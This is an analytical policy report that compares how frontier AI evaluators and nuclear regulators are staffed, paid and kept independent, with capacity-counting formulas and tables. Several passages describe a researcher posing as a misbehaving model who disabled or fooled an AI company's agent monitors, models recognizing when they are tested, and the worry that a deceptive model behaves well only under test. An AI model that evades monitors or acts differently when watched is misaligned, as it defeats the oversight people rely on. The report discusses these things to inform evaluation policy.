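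The same pressure affected a larger project, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. METR offered the companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them drop out without publicity. METR contested few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The companies could approve which of their secrets appeared in the report but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

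I would be surprised if any evaluator that relied on voluntary access could avoid such compromises. 

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can take longer to agree to the next evaluation, without breaking a contract or complaining in public.

Evaluators are also linked to AI companies through the job market. Barnes wrote that METR competes for staff with AI companies, where pay is rising rapidly. An evaluator may therefore be judging a future employer. Apollo's rule on financial interests covers someone who owns shares in a company, but not someone who hopes to work there.

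Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies:

- evaluators disclose all their financial relationships;
- standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator;
- people wait for a period before moving between companies and evaluators, in either direction;
- someone urgently works out how to pay evaluators without making them depend on the companies they assess.

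Staff of METR, Apollo and other organizations that would gain from more demand for audits helped write the paper, although these proposals would mostly restrict those organizations. The waiting period would keep some of the few qualified people out of work they can do.

SecureBio has already adopted some rules of this kind from a standard it wrote with other evaluators. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results, and it says whether any cuts affect its conclusions. It publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is safe. It also keeps some test questions to itself, which helps it notice if a model does suspiciously well on the ones it has shared.

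### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a model just before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Apollo Research concluded in September 2026 that useful outside testing requires "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with the same access as its employees.

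METR had already tried this on a small scale when one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. An outsider who could test only the finished model could not have learned either of these things.

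In November 2026 Apollo Research announced a larger pilot covering training, testing and internal use, in which six evaluators would spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo promised public reports, which would also describe the limits of its access. OpenAI and Apollo agreed on the pilot between themselves, and OpenAI remains free to ignore the findings.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading AI companies, and give the government power to block risky training. The government could then act on an evaluator's warning even if the company disagreed.

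Evaluators' independence would depend heavily on who selects and pays them. The NRC stations its own inspectors at US nuclear plants, so they work alongside the operator's staff but are paid by the NRC. If AI companies chose and paid their evaluators, working alongside company staff every day could make the evaluators less independent than they are now.

### Licensing private evaluators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the required results, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The main argument is that private regulators could update their methods faster than a legislature can. Amodei similarly complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions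 move far too slowly for AI.

Fathom, a US non-profit, promotes a related idea called independent verification organizations. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. The bill did not pass that year.

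Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators accredit one another through a shared programme and that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. This body could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress in 2026. The Next Web reported in October, after the text leaked, that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

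| Proposal | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can overrule or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The company, from a licensed list | The company | The government, by revoking the licence |
| SB 813, as introduced | The company, from designated bodies | Probably the company | The attorney general, by revoking the designation |
| Brundage and colleagues | The company, on standard terms | The company, until a better model exists | The auditor of auditors, by revoking accreditation |
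| Anthropic's bill | Probably the company | Probably the company | No licensing body; the government would need a court to block a model |

All of these resemble Slovenia's nuclear system, where the company picks from a list of accredited reviewers, more than Germany's, where the authority picks the reviewer and the company pays. The danger is that companies will choose whichever evaluator is easiest to satisfy. Licensing evaluators helps only if the licensing body can recognize poor work, and for that it needs experts who could have done the evaluation themselves. Regulatory markets would let a government employ fewer testers, but it would still need to be an intelligent customer.

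It would be safer for a public body to assign evaluators and recover the cost from the companies. The industry would still pay, as it does for most of the NRC's research, but it would not choose its evaluators. The bill to put testing at DOE would go further and make the government responsible for the tests.

### How far evaluators agree, and how many there are

Published results rarely allow a direct comparison between evaluators. METR, Apollo and SecureBio all tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but for different dangers, so the lack of open disagreement between them is only weak evidence that they would agree. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are AI companies, reports that evaluators often design and analyse their studies differently because the field has no technical standards.

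Even tests from a single evaluator may not agree. Apollo Research found that its simpler tests for the abilities behind scheming poorly predicted how models did in its fuller tests of scheming. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and in May 2026 Apollo saw this most often in Meta's Muse Spark. Apollo warns that a deceptive model could behave well in a test and differently afterwards. Several evaluators could then reach the same wrong conclusion about it.

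Readers can also take a result to mean more than it does. On 9 July 2026, Apollo reported no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. The same week, agents running on Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack. Both can be true because Apollo was comparing Sol with other models, which might have done the same. OpenAI sensibly recommends that evaluation reports state exactly which claim a test was meant to check and the evidence that the result is valid.

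Evaluators can make serious mistakes. Willison (2026) notes that Irregular hosted the misconfigured test environment that gave Claude live internet access during some of Anthropic's tests in 2026. A licensing system would have to check how securely evaluators run their tests as well as how well they design them.

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of qualified evaluators, but the number is clearly small. The Frontier Model Forum says few outside organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments. At the scale of Apollo's pilot, placing evaluators in all five companies that have agreements with CAISI would take 30 people at a time, more than METR's entire technical staff.

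Governments also draw on the same organizations. METR works with UK AISI and the EU's AI Office and belongs to a NIST consortium, while SecureBio does work for both CAISI and the EU. If a serious incident affected the US and Europe in the same week, both might call the same few people, who might already be at the offices of the AI company involved, at its invitation.

METR has released Hawk, its system for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. Governments can copy the software at almost no cost, but each still needs people who can tell when a result is wrong.

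## How to count outside support when comparing regulators

When the EU, the UK and the US all draw on the same few private evaluators, each can count those people as part of its own capacity to test AI models. Outside support is also hard to count when comparing nuclear regulators. A regulator's own headcount leaves out staff at the institutes and laboratories that do much of its analysis, but adding all of those staff would count many people who work on other things.

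The arrangements also differ in ways that no headcount captures.

| Case | Who pays | Who sets the work | Access to company information | Main conflict of interest | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | The state; until 2024 also a tax on operators | The regulator | Experts question operators directly | IRSN sold services to operators; ASNR's experts now belong to the body that decides | ASNR, or the government for the biggest authorisations |
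| Germany | Federal ministries pay for GRS, operators for TÜV reviews | The environment ministry for GRS, state authorities for the TÜVs | TÜV experts see documents and tests; GRS works mainly through the authorities | The TÜVs part-own GRS and sell services to industry | State ministries, under federal supervision |
| US, nuclear | Mostly the nuclear industry, through NRC fees | The NRC | The NRC can demand it | DOE laboratories also help to develop reactors | The NRC |
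| Japan | The state | The NRA | The NRA can demand it | Outside research bodies run facilities that the NRA regulates | The NRA |
| US laboratories, AI | DOE and the Commerce Department, each for its own work | DOE for nuclear tests, CAISI for most others | Companies' consent | Laboratories use and develop AI with the same companies | No regulator; the administration has held back some models |
| EU and UK, AI | The EU and the UK government | The AI Office; UK AISI | Legal power in the EU, consent in the UK | The testers' parent departments also promote AI | The Commission in the EU, the company in the UK |
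| Private and academic evaluators, AI | Companies, donors, investors and governments | Usually the company and the evaluator together | Companies' consent | Hope of further contracts, access or jobs | The company |

A year of an expert's time is worth more to the NRC, which can order the work and demand the applicant's data, than to CAISI, which has to ask for both. It still helps to know how many expert-years each body has, though that number depends heavily on how they are counted.

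### Four counting rules

There are at least four reasonable ways to count:

1. *Own staff.* Count only the regulator's employees.
2. *Whole support bodies.* Add everyone who works at the regulator's technical support organizations.
3. *Attributed staff-years.* Add only the part of each support body's yearly work that it does for this regulator.
4. *Attributed staff-years plus contracts.* Also add the work that the regulator buys elsewhere, converted from money into expert-years.

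The last of these can be written as a formula:

C = H + Σ(s × T) + M/c

C is the regulator's total capacity in full-time equivalents (FTE), and H is its own staff. For each support body, T is its staff and s is the share of its work done for the regulator. Σ adds up s × T across all the support bodies. M is the regulator's yearly spending on contracts with anyone not already included in T, and c is the yearly cost of one expert. The formula is only an illustration and has no official standing.

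Suppose a regulator has 100 employees. A 200-person institute spends 30 percent of its time on the regulator's questions, and the regulator also buys $10 million of outside work a year, at $250,000 per expert-year. The regulator has 100 people if we count only its own staff, and 300 if we add the whole institute. If we add only the institute's time spent on the regulator's questions, which is 60 staff-years, the total is 160. Including the 40 expert-years bought through contracts raises it to 200.

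The count of a regulator's own staff is the easiest number to find and the hardest to inflate. It also comes closest to measuring whether the regulator can be an intelligent customer, but it makes a regulator with a large dedicated institute look weak. Attributed staff-years are fairer if someone has recorded how the institute's staff spend their time.

### France before and after the merger

Before the merger, ASN had about 500 people. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IRSN employed 1,725 at the end of 2021, for a combined total of about 2,225. IRSN spent 52.6 percent of that year's €272 million budget on technical support and public service missions. If the same share of its staff counts as support for ASN, the combined capacity is about 1,407 people (500 + 907).

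That figure is too high. The 52.6 percent is a share of money rather than time, and it includes work for other ministries and the public. It comes to about €143 million, whereas IRSN's support for ASN cost €82.7 million the following year. The better number is the roughly 430 FTE that IRSN devoted to this support in 2022, which puts C at about 930.

Even this count may slightly understate France's total. ASN's 500 people include managers and administrators, while the 430 may include only those who worked on ASN's files. At IRSN's average cost per employee, €82.7 million would have paid for nearly 500 people. A total of 930 to 1,000 people seems reasonable.

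After the merger, ASNR had a staff ceiling of 2,025 FTE in 2025. Counting only its own staff, the French regulator had quadrupled in size, although nearly all of these people had already been working on nuclear safety and radiation protection for the state. The formula also gives a large increase, from about 930 to 2,025, because it counts everyone inside a regulator but only a share of the people outside. It therefore excluded most of IRSN's researchers in 2024 and included all of them in 2025.

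A fair comparison treats internal and external experts alike. It can either count only the time that the regulator's own researchers and analysts spend on its questions, or include research for both groups. The first approach isn't possible with France's budget, which doesn't separate research from safety reviews.

Counting only a regulator's own staff could badly mislead anyone comparing countries. France has 57 power reactors and the US about 95. The French regulator had about 9 employees per reactor before the merger and 36 after it, compared with 29 at the NRC. A ranking by own staff would have moved France from far below the US to well above it, even though no French reactor got more attention.

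### GRS by client

We can also estimate s from each client's share of revenue. GRS had 354 employees at the end of 2025. The environment ministry and the federal offices for radiation protection and nuclear waste supplied 41.9 percent of its revenue, apart from research funding. If revenue is proportional to working time, the equivalent of about 148 employees worked for these clients.

The ministry's research grants brought in another 31.9 percent. Including them raises the figure from 148 to about 261. This research supports GRS's advice to the ministry, but it is GRS's own work rather than a service the ministry orders, so it makes sense to report 148 and list the other 113 separately as research.

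The estimate also depends on who counts as staff. GRS's 2022 profile lists about 400 staff, of whom about 350 are experts. Applying the 41.2 percent share from the same document gives an estimate of 165 if all staff are counted and 144 if only experts are.

Neither figure comes close to a total for Germany. A total would have to include the nuclear staff of the environment ministry, the waste office and the state authorities, plus the TÜV experts. Leaving out the TÜVs would make Germany appear to have very little outside review, because the TÜVs do most of it.

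### The NRC and its contracts

The NRC's research office is an internal support organization, so its staff are already counted in H, which was 2,802 FTE in the 2026 budget. M/c is the uncertain part.

The NRC's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers* list $104.8 million of direct non-staff spending, mainly on contracts, in the reactor and materials programmes. They also contain two possible values for c. The first is an employee's pay and benefits, about $229,000 a year. The second is the full cost, $497,000, which adds a share of the cost of managers, offices, computers and other support for each employee who does regulatory work.

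The $104.8 million in contracts buys about 458 expert-years at the lower cost and about 211 at the higher one. That brings the total to between 3,013 and 3,260, so contracts add 8 to 16 percent to the NRC's own staff.

The lower total is probably closer, because a laboratory's price also covers managers and buildings, and some of the $104.8 million must pay for things like software. But that sum leaves out activities that the NRC doesn't finance through fees. Subtracting the other amounts from the agency's budget suggests about $28 million in non-staff spending on these activities. Including all of it would raise the range to between 267 and 580 expert-years. The papers don't show how much of the money goes to DOE laboratories.

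The full cost is also an odd measure of what experts cost, because it rises when an agency has fewer employees to share its overheads. The NRC's final fee rule, *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), raised the agency's hourly rate from $318 to $337, mainly because the NRC expected to have about 121 fewer employees doing direct work. The same $104.8 million in contractor support would count as 219 expert-years at the 2025 rate but 210 at the 2026 rate, so that support would appear to have shrunk because the NRC expected to have fewer staff of its own.

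Counting hours would avoid the problem, because prices would not affect the count. The NRC estimates that an employee who does direct work spends 1,481 of 2,087 paid hours a year on it, and the rest on leave, training and administration. If the NRC published the hours that laboratories billed, dividing them by 1,481 would give a figure comparable with the number of the agency's own direct staff.

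M has to be yearly spending, so a contract total that covers several years will overstate outside support. For example, the NRC Office of the Inspector General counted $365 million of laboratory agreements in 2009. Dividing that multiyear total by c gives more than 700 expert-years, even at the full cost.

By these estimates, the NRC had 5.6 times as many staff of its own as the French regulator before the merger, and was 3.2 to 3.5 times as large with outside support included. Compared with ASNR in 2025, the NRC has only 1.4 times as many staff of its own.

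### What the IAEA's 2015 figures show

The IAEA collected budget and staff figures from support organizations in 2015. The figures are too old to describe these organizations today, but they cover several countries on roughly the same basis.

| Support organization, 2015 | Budget | Permanent staff | Budget per person | Research share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC research office, US | €90m | 205 | €439,000 | 55% |
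| Joint Research Centre, nuclear directorate, EU | €100m | 260 | €385,000 | 48% |
| IRSN, France | €280m | 1,624 | €172,000 | 41% |
| GRS, Germany | €60m | 350 | €171,000 | 54% |
| KINS, South Korea | €88m | 530 | €166,000 | 15% |
| Bel V, Belgium | €12m | 80 | €150,000 | 10% |

The NRC's research office had about two and a half times as much money per employee as IRSN, probably because the office spent much of its budget at the national laboratories, whose staff aren't counted among its 205 employees.

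Budgets allow a rough comparison of what regulators spend on staff and on everything else. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* lists $61.7 million and 156 FTE for research on operating and new reactors in 2026. At $229,000 per FTE, pay and benefits would cost about $36 million, leaving $26 million, or $167,000 per FTE, for laboratories, firms and other purchases. ASNR's 2025 budget comes to about €110,000 per FTE for staff and €67,000 for everything else.

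At about $1.15 to the euro, the NRC's research programmes have around €167,000 more per person than ASNR. Slightly more than half of that difference comes from higher staff costs per person, and the rest from larger purchases. Purchased laboratory work therefore explains at most about half of the gap today, and probably a similar share in 2015. The comparison is loose because ASNR also inspects plants and issues licences. The EU's Joint Research Centre also has a high cost per person, but because it runs expensive nuclear laboratories of its own.

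Comparing staff numbers makes the NRC's research office look too small next to IRSN because it buys so much of its research, while comparing budgets makes it look too large because American employees cost more. Converting the $26 million for outside research in the 2026 budget into expert-years would add between 52 and 114 people to the 156 on the NRC's payroll.

Bel V had 80 people supporting the Belgian regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control. Only about a tenth of its budget went to research, so most of its staff were presumably doing reviews and inspections. If nearly all of that work was for the agency, then s, the share of Bel V's work done for the regulator, is close to 1, and counting all of its staff gives almost the same result as counting only the staff-years attributed to the regulator. The choice matters a great deal for IRSN and GRS, which did far more research and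 had far more work for other clients.

A count of the South Korean regulator's own staff would leave out the 530 people at the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), including its plant inspectors. A second institute, with 81 people, supports the regulator on non-proliferation and control of nuclear materials. Neither country's total can be calculated here because the regulators' own staff numbers for 2015 are missing.

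Whether to count those 81 people depends on which country's regulator is on the other side of the comparison. ASNR's report on 2025 compares 16 nuclear authorities by legal status and by seven fields of work, but not by staff or money. The NRC works in all seven fields and the Swiss authority in only four. One of the seven is the protection of nuclear materials against theft and sabotage, which ASNR doesn't regulate. The South Korean institute for nuclear materials therefore belongs in a comparison with the NRC but not in one with ASNR.

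ASNR's caution about numbers seems wise, because regulators can differ as much in scope as in outside support. Of the NRC's 2,802 FTE, only 1,698 are in its reactor safety programme. Another 463 deal with nuclear materials and waste, and most of the rest provide corporate support.

### CAISI and the EU AI Office

The same rules work for AI testing, even though CAISI isn't a regulator, but much of the data is missing.

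The best available figure for CAISI's own staff is the estimate that its funding would pay for about 43 people. The estimate divides the whole budget by c, here $350,000 per person, so it already includes anyone CAISI could hire through contracts. Adding the value of SecureBio's contract would count the same money twice. At the same rate, the $27 million the president requested for 2027 would pay for 77 people, and the $84 million that the institute thinks CAISI's tasks require would pay for 240.

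The national laboratories haven't published how many hours their staff spend testing frontier models, so s × T could be a handful of people or several dozen. Counting all their staff would greatly overstate the support, because they employ tens of thousands of people and almost none of them do this testing.

The EU AI Office had 40 people working on AI safety before its enforcement powers began, and 71 in the two units that deal with compliance and advanced models. Its €9.08 million tender would buy about 53 expert-years at IRSN's old cost per person, or about 30 at the American estimate for AI specialists. If the contracts run for three years, that is equivalent to 10 to 18 full-time experts over that period. The office would then have between 50 and 89 people, depending on the cost per expert and which staff are counted. The 40 posts the Commission expects to add during 2027 would add more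 capacity each year than the tender.

Three things are missing for the EU:

- the time that the Joint Research Centre spends on AI models for the office;
- what ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, contributes;
- how many days a year the 60 members of the scientific panel work.

Counting each of the EU's 60 panel members as a full-time person would almost double the office's capacity on paper. ASNR's standing group on reactors has 36 members and met on 12 days in 2025, including one site visit. Assuming 220 working days in a year, that is equivalent to about two full-time people, not counting time spent reading files. At the same pace, the EU panel would add about three.

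Expert-years also leave out computing power, which matters more for AI than for reactors. METR's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing, more than one CAISI specialist costs in a year. As AI models do more of the analysis, the number of people will become a worse measure of how much an evaluator can test, so computing power probably needs its own figure.

### Double counting

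The simplest kind of double counting comes from secondments. IRSN had 23 employees on secondment to ASN, and if both bodies counted them, the French total of 2,225 was 23 too high.

Counting both a support body's staff and the money that pays them causes a larger error. German federal authorities paid GRS about €20 million for commissioned work in 2025. At GRS's average revenue per employee, that sum is equivalent to the 148 people already attributed to the authorities, so adding both would give 296. M in the formula therefore leaves out payments to any body already in T.

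Several countries can also count the same experts. In the IAEA's table, the Joint Research Centre's 260 nuclear staff support all European regulators. If the dozen EU countries with power reactors each counted all 260, Europe would seem to have more than 3,000. SecureBio and METR create the same problem on a smaller scale. If CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office each counted METR's roughly 25 technical staff, the total would be about 75. Counting attributed time prevents this, as long as the shares for all of a body's clients total no more than 100 percent.

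Support organizations also hire outside help, so counting only their permanent staff understates their capacity. The IAEA says that a competent support organization typically relies on partners, contractors and consultants, particularly for subjects outside nuclear and radiation safety. Its table covers only permanent staff, so an organization that does everything itself will look larger than one that contracts out the same work.

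### Emergencies, research and control

Time spent in a normal year is a poor measure of emergency support. During the Fukushima accident, the crisis team at GRS wrote more than 200 situation reports for the German government. In a quiet year, the same people may spend only a few days on exercises. Counting only those days would miss nearly all of this capacity, but counting the team as full-time staff would overstate the help available for ordinary reviews.

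In an emergency, an institute can put other work aside, so its total staff (T) is a better guide than the share that normally works for the regulator (s × T). Counting whole support bodies therefore overstates capacity for routine work but is fairly sensible for a crisis. A regulator could report the number of experts it can call on within a day separately from its yearly total. Two governments that rely on the same team should disclose that they share it.

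The case for counting research as part of outside support is strong when comparing two regulators over a decade, but weaker when comparing how many files they can review this year. In 2021, IRSN spent about 74 cents on research for every euro it spent on technical support and public service. If the experts who provided ASN's 430 FTE of support needed research in the same proportion to keep their skills, counting it would raise that figure to about 750.

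Counting research staff the same way for both countries matters more than whether they are included. The NRC's 2,802 FTE include its research staff, so a comparison with France before the merger should include some of IRSN's research staff, giving a French total of about 1,250. A comparison limited to reviews and inspections should exclude research staff from both totals.

Some experts aren't under the regulator's control. CAISI, for instance, can't order a national laboratory to drop other work and test a model, and it has even less control over university researchers who happen to publish a useful test. I would count only work for which the public body can set the question and the deadline, and list the rest as help that may be available.

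This excludes some of the most valuable experts, including the nuclear weapons designers at DOE's laboratories. But if CAISI counts them as its own, it may promise a test that DOE later has no time to run.

### One total or several lines

A critic could reasonably object to using C at all, because it treats an hour from an employee, an institute and a contractor as interchangeable when they aren't. A regulator with 90 employees and 10 contract experts has the same C as one with 10 employees and 90 contract experts, but the second may be unable to judge its contractors' work. C also doesn't measure willingness to act, which Japan's NISA lacked before Fukushima.

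The best reply is to publish the parts separately.

| Authority or testing unit | Own staff, FTE | Support bodies' work for it, FTE | Bought expert-years per year | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2022 | about 500 | about 430 | no figure | ASN's other purchases |
| France, 2025 | 2,025 | none | about 1 | Split between research, reviews and decisions |
| Germany, federal, 2025 | no figure | 148, plus 113 on research | no figure | Ministry, states and TÜVs |
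| NRC, 2026 | 2,802 | none | 211–458 | Laboratories' share of contracts |
| Belgium, 2015 | no figure | up to 80 | no figure | Regulator's own staff |
| South Korea, 2015 | no figure | up to 530, or 611 with nuclear materials | no figure | Regulator's own staff |
| CAISI, 2026 | up to 43, including contracts | no figure | included in own staff | Headcount; laboratories' hours |
| EU AI Office, 2026 | 40–71 | no figure | 10–18, over three years | Joint Research Centre; panel; ENISA |

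Listing in-house staff and outside support separately shows that France's merger moved people from one category to the other. It also shows that the EU AI Office relies on contractors for a larger share of its capacity than the NRC does, which a total would hide.

Separate columns have a drawback, since a minister or journalist who wants to know which regulator is bigger will probably add them up anyway. A total is still useful for checking whether a reorganization has really added experts, if the same counting rule applies before and after. I would trust it much less for comparing countries, because the gaps differ so much from row to row.

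Filling those gaps mostly requires keeping records. The NRC bases its estimate of 1,481 hours on three years of its employees' time records. IRSN could say how much staff time went to ASN, but Japan's NRA had no such breakdown in 2016. AI testing units are still small enough to start keeping such records now, though the laboratories and contractors that work for them would have to report their hours too.
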